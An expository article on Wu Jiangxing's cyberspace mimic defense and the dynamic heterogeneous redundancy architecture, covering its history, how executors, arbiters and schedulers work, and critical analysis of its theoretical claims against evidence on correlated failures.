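# Wu Jiangxing's cyberspace mimic defense and the dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture

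## What is mimic defense, and where did it come from?

Cyberspace mimic defense (网络空间拟态防御, CMD) is a method of building computer systems, proposed by the Chinese engineer Wu Jiangxing in the early 2010s. Such a system, for example a router or a web server, contains several components that do the same job but are built differently. They may use different processors, operating systems or programs. The system sends each request to several components at once and compares their outputs before releasing one. If one component's output differs from the rest, the system can take that component offline and clean, rebuild or replace it. Wu calls the components executors and the architecture dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR). He claims that this architecture protects a system against undiscovered vulnerabilities (unintended flaws that an attacker can use) and undiscovered backdoors (hidden ways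 in, planted on purpose).

### The problem of unknown flaws

Most security products have to know something about an attack before they can stop it. A virus scanner compares files with patterns from known malicious code. A patch can be written only after somebody has found the flaw. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems work largely from rules and signatures, which people can write only if they have some idea of what to look for. In *做网络空间游戏规则的改变者*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Li and Yang describe this with a proverb about mending the pen after losing the sheep, meaning that the defender suffers the damage first and makes repairs afterwards.

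Backdoors make matters worse, because the person who planted one has no reason to report it. A telephone company that buys a router also buys chips, firmware and software libraries from many suppliers in many countries. Its engineers can inspect some of these and may find a backdoor, but a clean result does not prove that there is none. Wu's group assumes that no country or organization can rid its systems of every flaw, or control every step of design, production and supply. An attacker needs only one flaw. In *Mimic Defense Technology* (2016), Luo, Tong and colleagues, including Wu, call the result an unbalanced situation in which attack is easy and defense is hard.

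Wu's approach assumes the flaws exist and tries to make them hard to exploit, without having to find them. It relies on the idea that an attack that takes over one executor will usually leave a differently built one giving the right answer. This aim is narrower than security in general. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, every executor will correctly accept it, so comparing their outputs reveals nothing. Wu's group expects engineers to combine mimic defense with firewalls, encryption and other protections.

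Wu has since extended the same argument to AI. Eastmoney's *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界* (2026) summarizes a speech he gave in Beijing in October 2026, in which he said that autonomous AI-driven attacks are surpassing the abilities of human experts and overstretching passive defense.

### From mimic computing to mimic defense

Wu came to security from telephone switching. Li and Yang call him the "father of China's program-controlled switch", a telephone exchange in which software sets up the calls. He directs the national research center for digital switching systems in Zhengzhou, usually called NDSC after its English initials.

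According to Li and Yang, the idea began in 2008 with a video of an octopus that kept changing its shape and appearance. Biologists call an organism's imitation of another organism or of its surroundings mimicry, and Wu wondered whether a computer network could hide in a similar way, behind a structure that outsiders could neither predict nor work out. Li and Yang wrote this in November 2016, when Wu was showing mimic defense at the World Internet Conference. An earlier report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, *我成功研制世界首台拟态计算机* (Wang, 2013), also names a mimic octopus as the inspiration, but for a new kind of high-performance computer, with security as a by-product. The octopus may well have inspired both, but Wu's team built the computer first.

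The team called its approach mimic computing. An ordinary computer has a fixed physical structure and adapts to a task through added layers of software, whereas a mimic computer was meant to adapt the structure itself. As Wang describes it, the machine monitors how busy its computing resources are, their temperature and power use, and the state of the application, then assembles a structure to suit the job. *A novel type of Automata for dynamic, heterogeneous and random architectures* (2017) quotes the guiding idea that "the application determines the structure and the structure determines the performance". The team wanted to reduce electricity use. According to Wang, each of the world's ten fastest computers drew several megawatts, about as much as the public lighting of a medium-sized Chinese city.

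On 21 September 2013 an expert panel in Shanghai accepted a prototype that the team had built under the 863 programme, a state plan for high-technology research. Wang reports that on typical applications its efficiency was between ten-odd and a hundred-odd times that of conventional high-performance computers, but he doesn't name the applications or the computers used for comparison. Chen's *South China Morning Post* article, *Chinese military scientists develop secret, octopus-mimicking computer*, noted that nobody had revealed precisely how the prototype worked. The efficiency figure is believable for chosen cases, because hardware arranged for one task can beat a general-purpose machine at that task by a wide margin. It is little guide to performance on everyday workloads and does not measure security.

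Wang's report covers security in only one sentence. Because a mimic computer can change its structure, the scientists also proposed "mimic security", which would alter the environment that viruses and Trojans need to survive. Wang adds a national motive, writing that mimic computing might offer China an architectural way out of its long dependence on others for core electronic components, high-end chips and basic software. Chen, citing Xinhua, reports that the expert panel hoped for Chinese chips and programs immune to sabotage from overseas.

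A mimic computer has many structures that can carry out the same function, and it picks among them for efficiency. A defender can use the same structures for security by switching among them, so that an attacker never faces the same target for long, and by running several at once and comparing their outputs. Wang's sentence from 2013 covers only the switching. The comparison, which became central to mimic defense, comes from the engineering of reliable machines.

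Li and Yang date the proposal of a theory of mimic defense to 2013 as well. Wu gathered more than ten universities and institutes around it, among them the PLA Information Engineering University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering. The formal project followed in March 2014. Wu (2020), in *Testing and Evaluation of the Mimic Defense Principle Verification System*, records that the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission assigned it to NDSC together with:

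- the No. 32 Research Institute of a state electronics group;
- Zhejiang University, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University;
- the equipment makers ZTE, FiberHome and Maipu.

The teams' task was to find out whether the principle worked in information and communication networks. They built a router as the special-purpose case and a web server as the general-purpose one. They finished both systems in November 2015 and ran their own tests. In January 2016, the Ministry of Science and Technology approved the outside test that made mimic defense widely known in China.

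Writers disagree about when mimic defense began. Li and Yang date it to 2013, the year of the prototype and the first mention of a defense. *Meaning and Vision of Mimic Computing and Mimic Security Defense* (Wu, 2014), published in a Chinese telecommunications journal in July 2014, presented the two ideas as a single system of technology. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) seem to count from that year, since their *Survey on the development of mimic defense in cyberspace* covers "the past 8 years". *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* (2024) dates the proposal to 2016, the year of the outside test and of Wu's journal article 网络空间拟态防御研究 ("Research on cyber mimic defense"). The later dates match publications and tests of an idea already in circulation in 2013.

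### Three older ideas

Engineers have long used redundancy to keep machines working when parts fail. In some aircraft, three computers calculate the same control signal, and if one goes wrong the other two outvote it. Suppose each computer gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.01, voting lowers the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 3,400.

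The calculation assumes that the components fail independently. Three identical computers running the same program share its mistakes, so an input that defeats one defeats them all. Designers of flight controls therefore use components with different designs, an arrangement known as a dissimilar redundancy structure (DRS). DRS is also useful for security. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Executer Synchronization in Highly Reliable Information System with Dissimilar Redundancy Architecture* that the components, called executors, behave alike in normal operation and diverge under malicious attack, so comparing them exposes the threat. But the set of components is fixed, so an attacker can study them for as long as it takes, and a method that has worked once will work again. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can also search for inputs that make several components fail together.

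Intrusion tolerance applied this kind of thinking to deliberate attacks. In the 1980s, researchers began adapting fault-tolerance methods that keep distributed systems consistent when some machines misbehave. An intrusion-tolerant system keeps providing correct service after an attacker takes over some of its components. Some designs start a recovery when a detector raises an alarm. Others mask bad answers by voting, and SITAR combined voting with detection. The main goal was to keep the service available. Luo and colleagues write that interest faded after about twenty years and blame the high cost of redundancy.

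Moving target defense instead keeps changing some feature of the system, such as its network addresses, its memory layout or the platform a program runs on, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. A 2011 US government research plan promoted it as a game-changing technology. Zheng and Siami Namin (2019), in *A Survey on the Moving Target Defense Strategies*, discuss it in the context of increasingly large and complex networks, in which many devices may go without updates. The changes must be frequent to be useful, but frequent changes slow the system down. Another limitation matters for Wu's argument. A moving target is still one system in one state at any given moment, so if an attack fits that state, there is no second system whose output can be compared with the first.

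### What Wu's group holds to be new

Mimic defense's claim to novelty rests mainly on combining three properties, which the 2024 *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* presents as the corners of a triangle: dynamics (the system changes over time), variety (its parts differ) and redundancy (several parts do the same work). The older approaches each have two of the three.

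| Approach | Changes over time | Differently built parts | Several parts on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving target defense | yes | yes | no |
| Dynamic redundancy with identical parts | yes | no | yes |
| Dissimilar redundancy structure | no | yes | yes |
| Mimic defense | yes | yes | yes |

The survey calls this an "impossible triangle" and goes too far in claiming that traditional defenses cannot have all three properties at once. The triangle sorts designs by what they lack, but it does not prove that earlier engineers could not have combined the three. It also has no separate entry for intrusion tolerance, although that field already had voting among replicas. The field had a form of cleaning too, described in a 2009 paper by Bangalore and Sood, which the survey cites, on securing web servers through "self-cleansing intrusion tolerance".

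Luo and colleagues argue that intrusion tolerance mostly protects availability, while mimic defense aims at security as a whole. They add that because the vote suppresses a compromised executor's output, an attack that succeeds inside the system looks from outside as if it had failed, and the attacker loses the feedback needed to improve it. Moving target defense differs in emphasis, since it tries to hide the target and does not check its output. Their hope for relatively strong protection at relatively low cost is harder to accept. By their own account, the expense of redundancy probably held intrusion tolerance back, and mimic defense also has to run several executors where an ordinary system runs one.

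### Wu's books

Wu has set out the theory in a series of books whose titles are easy to confuse, partly because English translations vary. The first was a 2017 introduction in Chinese. In 2018 Science Press in Beijing published 网络空间拟态防御原理：广义鲁棒控制与内生安全, or "Principles of Cyberspace Mimic Defense: Generalized Robust Control and Endogenous Security". Reference lists also translate parts of this title as "mimetic defense" and "Endogenous Safety & Security", the latter because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. In engineering, robust control means keeping a machine working as intended despite disturbances. Wu generalizes it by treating cyberattacks as disturbances, along with random faults. Endogenous security is his broader term for security that comes from a system's own structure rather than from protection added around it.

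The English book, *Cyberspace Mimic Defense: Generalized Robust Control and Endogenous Security*, has the same subtitle and nearly the same title. Springer published it in December 2019 with a copyright date of 2020, so citations differ by a year. It has 735 pages and 14 chapters in two parts. Part I opens with the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors, followed by a formal description of attacks and a review of existing defenses. Chapters on diversity, randomness and redundancy come before the DHR architecture in chapter 7 and the theory of mimic defense in chapters 8 and 9. The rest covers engineering, costs, examples, the test of the Shanghai systems and trials in working networks.

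The matching subtitle suggests that *Cyberspace mimic defense* (Wu, 2020) is an English version of the 2018 work, but the book is not clearly labeled as a translation. A French defense library's record of the book names Wu as the author and lists no translator.

Also in 2020, Science Press published 网络空间内生安全：拟态防御与广义鲁棒控制, "Endogenous Security in Cyberspace: Mimetic Defense and Generalized Robust Control". This title reverses the terms, putting endogenous security in the main title and mimic defense in the subtitle.

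Wu's newest monograph, 网络内生安全哲学与数学原理 (roughly "The Philosophy and Mathematical Principles of Network Endogenous Security"), continues in that direction and no longer has mimic defense in its title. Su and Ji (2026), in *我国在新一代通信网内生安全领域取得多项新成果*, report that Wu released it at a conference in Nanjing on 5 December 2026. Shen (2026), in *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会举行*, describes it as an account of the theoretical basis of endogenous security in philosophical and mathematical terms.

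## How does the dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture work?

A DHR system looks like one ordinary service to its users. *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) divides it into five parts: an input agent, a pool of executors, the set of executors currently online, an arbiter and a scheduler.

Suppose a company protects its website with this architecture. It has five executors that all run the same web application and keeps three online at a time, starting with A, B and C.

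| Executor | Operating system | Web server software |
|---|---|---|
| A | Linux | Apache |
| B | Windows | IIS |
| C | FreeBSD | nginx |
| D | OpenBSD | lighttpd |
| E | Linux | Caddy |

### One request through the system

When a visitor asks for a page, the input agent makes three copies of the request and sends one to each online executor. The executors process the request separately and send their outputs to the arbiter, which compares the three, finds that they match and releases one. The visitor receives a single page, with no sign that three executors produced it.

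Now an attacker sends a request that exploits a flaw in Apache. Executor A responds with a file of passwords, while B and C return an error page. The arbiter releases the error page and reports A to the scheduler, which takes A offline and brings in D from the pool. The scheduler then restores A from a clean copy, or rebuilds it from other components, before returning it to the pool. The password file reaches the arbiter but not the attacker. This works only if A has no other way to send data out, so engineers must route all of its traffic through the arbiter.

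Requests that change data need extra handling. If three executors each placed a customer's order, the customer would buy everything three times. A designer can prevent this by giving each executor its own database, or by having the arbiter compare the three database commands and carry out one. With separate databases, an executor that has just been cleaned must receive recent changes before it can vote, because otherwise its output would differ from the others' even without an attack.

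### Making the executors different

According to *Decentralized Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy Architecture Based on Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2026), early studies of DHR focused on executors with different processor types, such as x86, ARM and MIPS. But machines with different processors may still share a compiler, operating system kernel or algorithm implementation, so later work moved to deeper layers.

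*Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* groups design methods by whether the software is open source and whether engineers have modified its source code. The choice of method affects which flaws the executors can still share. For example, compiling one program in two ways changes where its data sit in memory, which can break an attack that depends on a particular address. But if the programmer forgot to check a password, both versions will have the same mistake. Independently written programs offer better protection but cost more.

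Mixing components is a cheaper way to fill the pool. Three operating systems and three web servers give nine combinations, but each combination shares a component with four of the other eight, so the scheduler needs to measure how much executors differ. Many methods split executors into layers and look for vulnerabilities that two of them share in the same layer, sometimes giving more weight to more dangerous ones. Fu and colleagues object that these methods make strong assumptions about what counts as a vulnerability and are hard to apply to executors with nothing in common.

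Their alternative looks only at inputs and outputs. Let *V*(*f*) be the set of inputs for which executor *f* gives a wrong output. The similarity of two executors is the probability that a random input defeats both:

similarity(*f*₁, *f*₂) = *P*(*V*(*f*₁) ∩ *V*(*f*₂))

The difference between two executors is one minus their similarity. If each fails on 1% of inputs, their similarity is 0.01% when the failures are independent and 1% when they fail on the same inputs. The definition extends to larger groups, so for five executors the measure is the probability that at least three fail together. This is cautious, since three wrong executors win a vote only if their wrong outputs also match.

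Nobody knows the full set *V*(*f*), so Fu and colleagues estimate the probability from inputs already seen, assuming that these are independent random samples. That assumption fails under attack, because two executors may share only one bad input in a billion, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A low similarity score is therefore some indication of how hard it is to find such an input, but a much weaker indication of what happens once an attacker has found one.

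### Comparing the outputs

The simplest arbiter takes a majority vote. It can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change when the content changes, instead of whole pages. The 2026 Raft design does this in a prototype with five differing nodes. It spreads the arbiter's decisions over several machines because, if there were only one arbiter, an attacker who controlled it would control the result.

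Web servers that are working correctly often produce slightly different output for the same request. One may show a time a second later than another, list the same items in a different order, or name its own software in the response. An arbiter that compares every byte would raise an alarm on nearly every page. Designers can remove such details before the comparison, put lists into a standard order, or supply all the executors with the same clock and random numbers. But if the arbiter ignores a field, a compromised executor may be able to hide stolen data in it.

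Sometimes all three outputs differ. *Dynamic Scheduling Algorithm in Cyber Mimic Defense Architecture of Volunteer Computing* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that then decides whether to hold a second vote using another method. If that also fails, the operator has to choose between safety and availability. The arbiter can return an error, which protects the data but lets an attacker interrupt the service, or it can release the output of the executor with the best record, which may be wrong.

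Weighted voting uses such records in every decision. An executor that has rarely disagreed with the majority might get more weight, or the arbiter might count agreement between a Linux and a Windows machine more heavily than agreement between two Linux machines. The weights need limits, because with weights of 3, 1 and 1, the favored executor outvotes the other two combined, and an attacker needs to subvert only that one. An attacker can also exploit the records by letting a subverted executor behave well until it has built up a good record.

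### Why rotation needs feedback

A dissimilar redundancy structure, in which the set of executors never changes, could also do all of this. Wu (2022), in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, accepts that such a structure can suppress many unknown attacks, but argues that its defense weakens as attackers study it. He explains this in terms of information entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Each trial removes some of the attacker's uncertainty about the system, and a fixed structure cannot restore it.

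Changing the online set achieves less on its own than one might expect. Before each attack attempt, the scheduler randomly draws three of the company's five executors, which gives ten possible sets. Suppose an attacker has found a flaw in Linux that makes both A and E return the same wrong output.

| Linux executors online | Sets out of 10 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | The wrong output wins the vote |
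| One | 6 | The arbiter sees a disagreement |
| Neither | 1 | The attack has no effect |

Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. If failed attempts have no consequence, the attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the company had picked one set at random and kept it, the attack would have had a 30% chance of always working and a 70% chance of never working. In both cases the system is open to the attack 30% of the time on average. Rotation cuts each success short, which can matter a lot to an attacker who needs hours inside the system, but it does not stop a patient attacker who needs to succeed only once.

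For this reason Wu relies on feedback. Six of the ten sets contain exactly one of the Linux executors, and in those sets the attack causes a disagreement that reveals it. If the first disagreement ends the attack, the attacker can succeed only by meeting a set with both Linux executors before a set with exactly one. The probability of this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one in three, however long the attacker waits.

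Cleaning A after the disagreement removes anything the attacker has installed, but the clean copy still has the same Linux flaw. If A returns to the pool unchanged, the attacker can try again and the 97% applies again. To prevent this, the system has to change something the attack depends on, such as by rebuilding A with a different operating system or blocking the request that caused the disagreement. Li and colleagues list several responses of this kind. The scheduler can remove or replace the suspect executor, reconfigure it or, if necessary, change all the online executors. It then checks the next votes to see whether it must act again.

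Feedback also misses attacks that never produce a disagreement for the arbiter to detect. For example, an attacker may take control of A and leave its web pages unchanged, wait until E comes online, take control of that too, and only then alter the output of both. Cleaning executors that appear healthy can disrupt this kind of attack, so a scheduler needs triggers other than an alarm.

### Deciding when to change

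A fixed timetable is easy to run, but an attacker who works out the interval knows how long they have after each change. Li and colleagues also object to completely random intervals, which they say cannot guarantee reliability. They give each executor its own random limit, on either its running time or the number of tasks it handles, and replace it when it reaches that limit. The limits follow a normal distribution, so most are near a chosen average, but an outsider still cannot predict any one of them. Their final version combines both kinds of limit in a multilevel queue and starts with executors that have little in common. In 150 simulated experiments, it did better on security and reliability than the four other schedulers they tested, including a completely random one.

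Replacing executors one at a time lets the others keep working. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) describes a closely related design for cloud web servers that takes this approach. Its prototype used the same software as executors A and B. Extra replicas keep the service running while others are offline being refreshed, and the administrator can adjust a setting to trade security against computing resources and speed.

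Schedulers also differ in whether they use the system's history to choose the next set of executors. Closed-loop schedulers use it, while open-loop schedulers ignore it. The *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* reports better results for closed-loop schedulers in adversarial experiments. *Scheduling Algorithm Based on Heterogeneity and Confidence for Mimic Defense*, for example, combines a measure of difference with a confidence score drawn from each executor's recent record. Even a simple rule can help. Never putting A and E online together would remove all three dangerous sets from the company's ten, but the scheduler could apply this rule only if the weakness they share was known in advance or learned from the system's history.

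### Schedulers that learn from attacks

In 2022, Fu and colleagues published an input-aware design that uses the votes to find such weaknesses. Whenever an executor's output differs from the arbiter's decision, the system records the input as one that this executor handles badly. It groups similar inputs and treats each group as one vulnerability. The scheduler then looks for executors whose groups overlap as little as possible, while trying to avoid weaknesses that the previous sets had in common. An attack that worked before the executors change should fail afterward.

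Fu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 executors, five of them online. Inputs were random points in a square, and each executor failed on inputs in ten circular areas. Over 100,000 inputs, DHR with random scheduling suffered 590 successful attacks and the input-aware design suffered 47. An intermediate version, which learned the weak areas but ignored earlier sets, suffered 58, so most of the gain came from the learning. Taking earlier sets into account had more effect on how many attacks still worked after a change of executors, which was 36 under random scheduling, two in the intermediate version and none in the input-aware design.

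The input-aware design might also save money by keeping fewer executors online. In a second simulation, with a pool of 25 executors, it had an average of 277 successful attacks over ten runs with five executors online, compared with 268 for ordinary DHR with seven. The runs varied widely, and each design did better in five of them.

These numbers show that the learning works when weaknesses have a shape it can learn, but they are a poor guide to real attacks. The ten circles cover up to 11% of the square, so each simulated executor fails far more often than working software does on ordinary traffic. The inputs were random, whereas an attacker would look for places where the circles overlap. The count also began only after the scheduler had learned enough to start using its strategy. To group web requests, the method has to know how far apart they are, which is hard to define. And if an attack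 wins the vote, the system marks the correct executors as faulty and learns from that mistake.

Fu and colleagues ran one test on real data, in which five different machine-learning classifiers sorted internet traffic after an attacker had corrupted 20% of the training examples. The combined system kept at least 97% of its accuracy, compared with 91–96% and 81–90% for two specialized defenses. The test covered only a single moment, so it supports voting among different classifiers but doesn't test the scheduling.

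*Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that uses the size of the differences between executors' outputs. Suppose three controllers report temperatures of 20.0, 20.1 and 35 degrees. A strict comparison finds no majority because all three outputs differ, but the distances between them show that the third is suspect. The arbiter considers how much each executor's deviation affects the overall decision, and the scheduler then balances quality of service against the overhead of switching executors. In simulations, the design lowered both the attack success rate and the average failure rate. The idea suits numerical outputs best, since a small difference in a password check or a network address can matter as much as a large one.

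Game theory adds an opponent who learns as well. A game-theoretic scheduler from 2025 uses EXP3, an algorithm for making repeated choices when an adversary may be influencing the rewards. Each of *N* units has a weight *w*, which rises when the unit performs well. The scheduler picks unit *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = (1 − γ) · *w*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ + γ / *N*

The first term favors units with a good record, and the second gives every unit some chance so that the scheduler keeps exploring. γ sets the balance between the two. The simulations had ten units with four online, which allows 210 sets, and an attacker who changed strategy when attacks seemed to be failing. EXP3 chose units more consistently than random selection did, but it was slow to stop choosing the best units when they began to perform badly.

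The simulated defender also learned after every round which attack method the opponent had used, a generous assumption for a defense against unknown attacks. Consistency may not be an advantage either, because a scheduler that settles on a few units gives the attacker a steadier target, and Wu introduced change to solve that problem.

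## Can it stop attacks through flaws nobody knows about?

In a 2022 paper in the journal *Engineering*, Wu claims that attacks using backdoors, viruses, Trojans or zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the defender) are "ineffective in principle" against a system with endogenous security. He separates two kinds of attack. A differential-mode attack makes the executors give different outputs, so comparing them exposes it. A common-mode attack makes enough executors give the same wrong output to win the vote. Wu calls an attack that passes the arbiter unnoticed an escape. He writes that, in theory, differential-mode escape cannot occur, while common-mode escape is extremely unlikely and may succeed only once.

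Wu also concedes in the paper that DHR cannot completely prevent common-mode escape, and he makes an exception for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access. His strongest claims come from a list of "expected" characteristics, so they describe what a system with endogenous security ought to do, not test results.

Wu's claim about differential-mode attacks is close to true by definition, since an attack counts as differential-mode only if it makes the outputs differ. The claim still depends on the arbiter, which may release a wrong answer when all three outputs differ.

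Common-mode attacks are harder to stop. An attacker who uses a separate flaw in each of two executors has to find both flaws, catch both executors online together and make them return the same wrong answer to the same request. This is much harder than attacking one machine, so Wu's confidence is reasonable here. But if the two executors share a flaw, finding that one flaw may be enough. The promise that an escape can happen only once is also doubtful, because an attack that wins the vote makes the arbiter report the uncompromised executor as faulty. Even a single escape may be enough for a thief to steal a customer database.

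### The relatively correct axiom

Wu's argument starts from what he calls the relatively correct axiom, which says that everyone has shortcomings but people who do the same task independently rarely make the same mistake. In *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace*, Wu (2022) requires that each person usually succeed at the task and that group members not collude. He compares the axiom to majority rule in a democracy and accepts that a majority will occasionally be wrong.

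He then replaces the people with executors. Nobody can predict what an unknown flaw will do to one executor, but in a group its effect must appear as either a disagreement or a matching error. Designers can make matching errors rarer by changing the number and types of executors or the voting rule.

Attackers make both conditions less likely to hold. An executor that handles ordinary traffic correctly may fail every time on an input an attacker has chosen, and an attacker who controls two executors can make them collude. It is also doubtful whether this should be an axiom. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They concluded that experiments cannot confirm it at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that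 the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

Wu's group also says that a defense against unknown flaws needs dynamics, variety and redundancy together. The *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* lists a theorem about this among the foundations of mimic defense. The weaknesses of designs that lack one of the three are a good reason to combine them, but they do not prove that every other defense must fail. Wu accepts that even a fixed set of different executors suppresses many unknown attacks. A memory-safe programming language needs none of the three, yet it rules out a whole class of memory errors, including undiscovered ones.

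### The coding-channel theorems

Wu supports the argument with two theorems modeled on those of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon proved in the 1940s that people can communicate reliably over a noisy channel. Every channel has a capacity *C*. If the sender transmits at a rate *R* below *C*, a long enough code with the right redundancy makes the probability of error as small as the sender likes.

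In Wu's version, the DHR system is the channel and each executor is a sub-channel. Attacks and random faults are noise, and the arbiter acts as the decoder. One theorem covers sub-channels without memory, where an error on one request has no effect on the next. If the noise arrives randomly, *R* < *C* and the number of sub-channels *n* is large enough, then there is a set of 2ⁿᴿ codewords for which the probability of a wrong output is

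*P*ₑ ≤ ε

for any positive ε, however small.

The other theorem deals with memory, which matters because a subverted executor stays subverted. Wu argues that cleaning and replacing executors removes this memory. The capacity *C*(*t*) then moves from an initial value to a steady one. As long as the rate stays below *C*(*t*), adding enough sub-channels again makes the error as small as desired.

Both theorems assume that noise arrives at random, but attackers choose when to strike and what to send. Wu himself describes attacks as non-random noise and says that Shannon's methods do not apply to them directly, yet he keeps the assumption of random arrival in both theorems. A defender of the theory could reply that the scheduler supplies the randomness. Information theorists have proved results about jammers who choose their own noise, provided that the sender and receiver share random choices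 the jammer cannot see. A secret rotation schedule might play a similar role, but it would not help against a flaw shared by every executor in the pool, because any executors the scheduler chose would have it.

Both theorems also require a large number of sub-channels, while real systems run a few executors. Like Shannon's theorem, they prove that a suitable code exists but don't show engineers how to find executors whose flaws are different enough.

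### What one shared flaw does

Suppose an attack has a probability of 0.1 of defeating each of three executors, independently of the others. The probability that it defeats at least two is then 0.028, by the formula used earlier for three flight computers.

Now add a 5% chance that all three share a flaw the attacker can use. The probability of losing the vote becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

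This calculation is cautious, since it assumes that two defeated executors always give the same wrong output. The shared flaw accounts for about two-thirds of the total risk. Adding executors does little to help:

| Executors | Separate flaws only | With a 5% chance of a flaw shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

The risk falls toward zero when the flaws are separate, as expected from the theorems, but never below 5% when there is a shared flaw. Voting among three executors still roughly halves the risk compared with using one, but the claim of "extremely low probability" is justified only if shared flaws are extremely rare.

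Other researchers have modeled attackers directly instead of treating them as noise. In *A Security Analysis Approach for Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy Model* (2021), Zheng, Hu and colleagues record in a matrix which executors have which vulnerabilities, then use it to derive the chances of success for attackers who act blindly or optimally, with or without collusion. This method suits Wu's problem better, but whoever fills in the matrix has to guess the entries for undiscovered flaws.

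Supporters of mimic defense have acknowledged gaps in its theory. In *A Review of the Basic Theory of Mimic Defense*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2016) listed among the problems still to solve how to prove scientifically that the method works and how to measure how well it works. In *Unveiling the Strategic Defense Mechanisms in Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy Architecture*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) credit DHR with "practical efficacy" but write that the theoretical basis for how it improves security remains "unestablished", and they use game theory to look for an explanation. Wu co-wrote that paper, which came out two years after his article in *Engineering*.

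### How often do separate designs fail together?

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

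Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The effect of voting can be calculated from the published counts. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Averaged over all 2,925 possible groups of three, at least two of the three programs failed on about 37 tests, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one test, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

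Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson found that programmers from both universities made the same mistakes, and they did not think the specification was to blame. They warned against generalizing from one small program and did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

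Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

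Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, but the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, close to the worst case of 419. So voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone but left the most common shared mistake almost untouched, which was to check the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

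Students and coding agents wrote these programs from a single specification, whereas a mimic system often uses existing products with separate histories. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) gives a better idea of how many flaws such products share. It covers 2,270 vulnerabilities that a US government database recorded in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. Systems from different families had few vulnerabilities in common, while those from the same family had many.

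The company in the earlier example ran executors on Linux, Windows and FreeBSD. If those systems were Red Hat, Windows 2000 and FreeBSD, with extra applications removed and attacks possible only over the network, the numbers would be as follows.

| Pair of systems | Shared vulnerabilities, 1994–2011 |
|---|---|
| Red Hat and FreeBSD | 5 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 4 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2000 | 1 |
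| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 85 |

At most ten flaws in 18 years would have affected a majority of the company's three operating systems, while Windows 2000 alone had 183. This strongly supports choosing components from different families. The true figure could be lower, because Garcia and colleagues assume that one exploit works on every system with the same flaw, and an attacker may have to write a new one for each. It could also be higher, because the database covers only reported flaws and the count leaves out flaws in the web server software.

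### Attacks that voting does not catch

Wu criticizes security products for not addressing what he calls the "soul question" of whether the added security components are themselves secure. The same question applies to the input agent and the arbiter, since an attacker who controls the arbiter controls the result. If the arbiter for the three executors above had a 1% chance of being compromised, the total risk would rise from 7.7% to about 8.6%.

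A subverted executor could send an output meant to exploit a flaw in the arbiter's software. Wu says endogenous security should cover problems in all of a system's "architectures, modules, and components", which would include the arbiter, but he gives no method there for securing it. Designers can spread the arbiter's work over several machines, as in the Raft-based prototype, or keep the arbiter simple enough that they can check all of its code. An arbiter that compares short numbers is easier to keep simple than one that has to parse web pages and sort lists.

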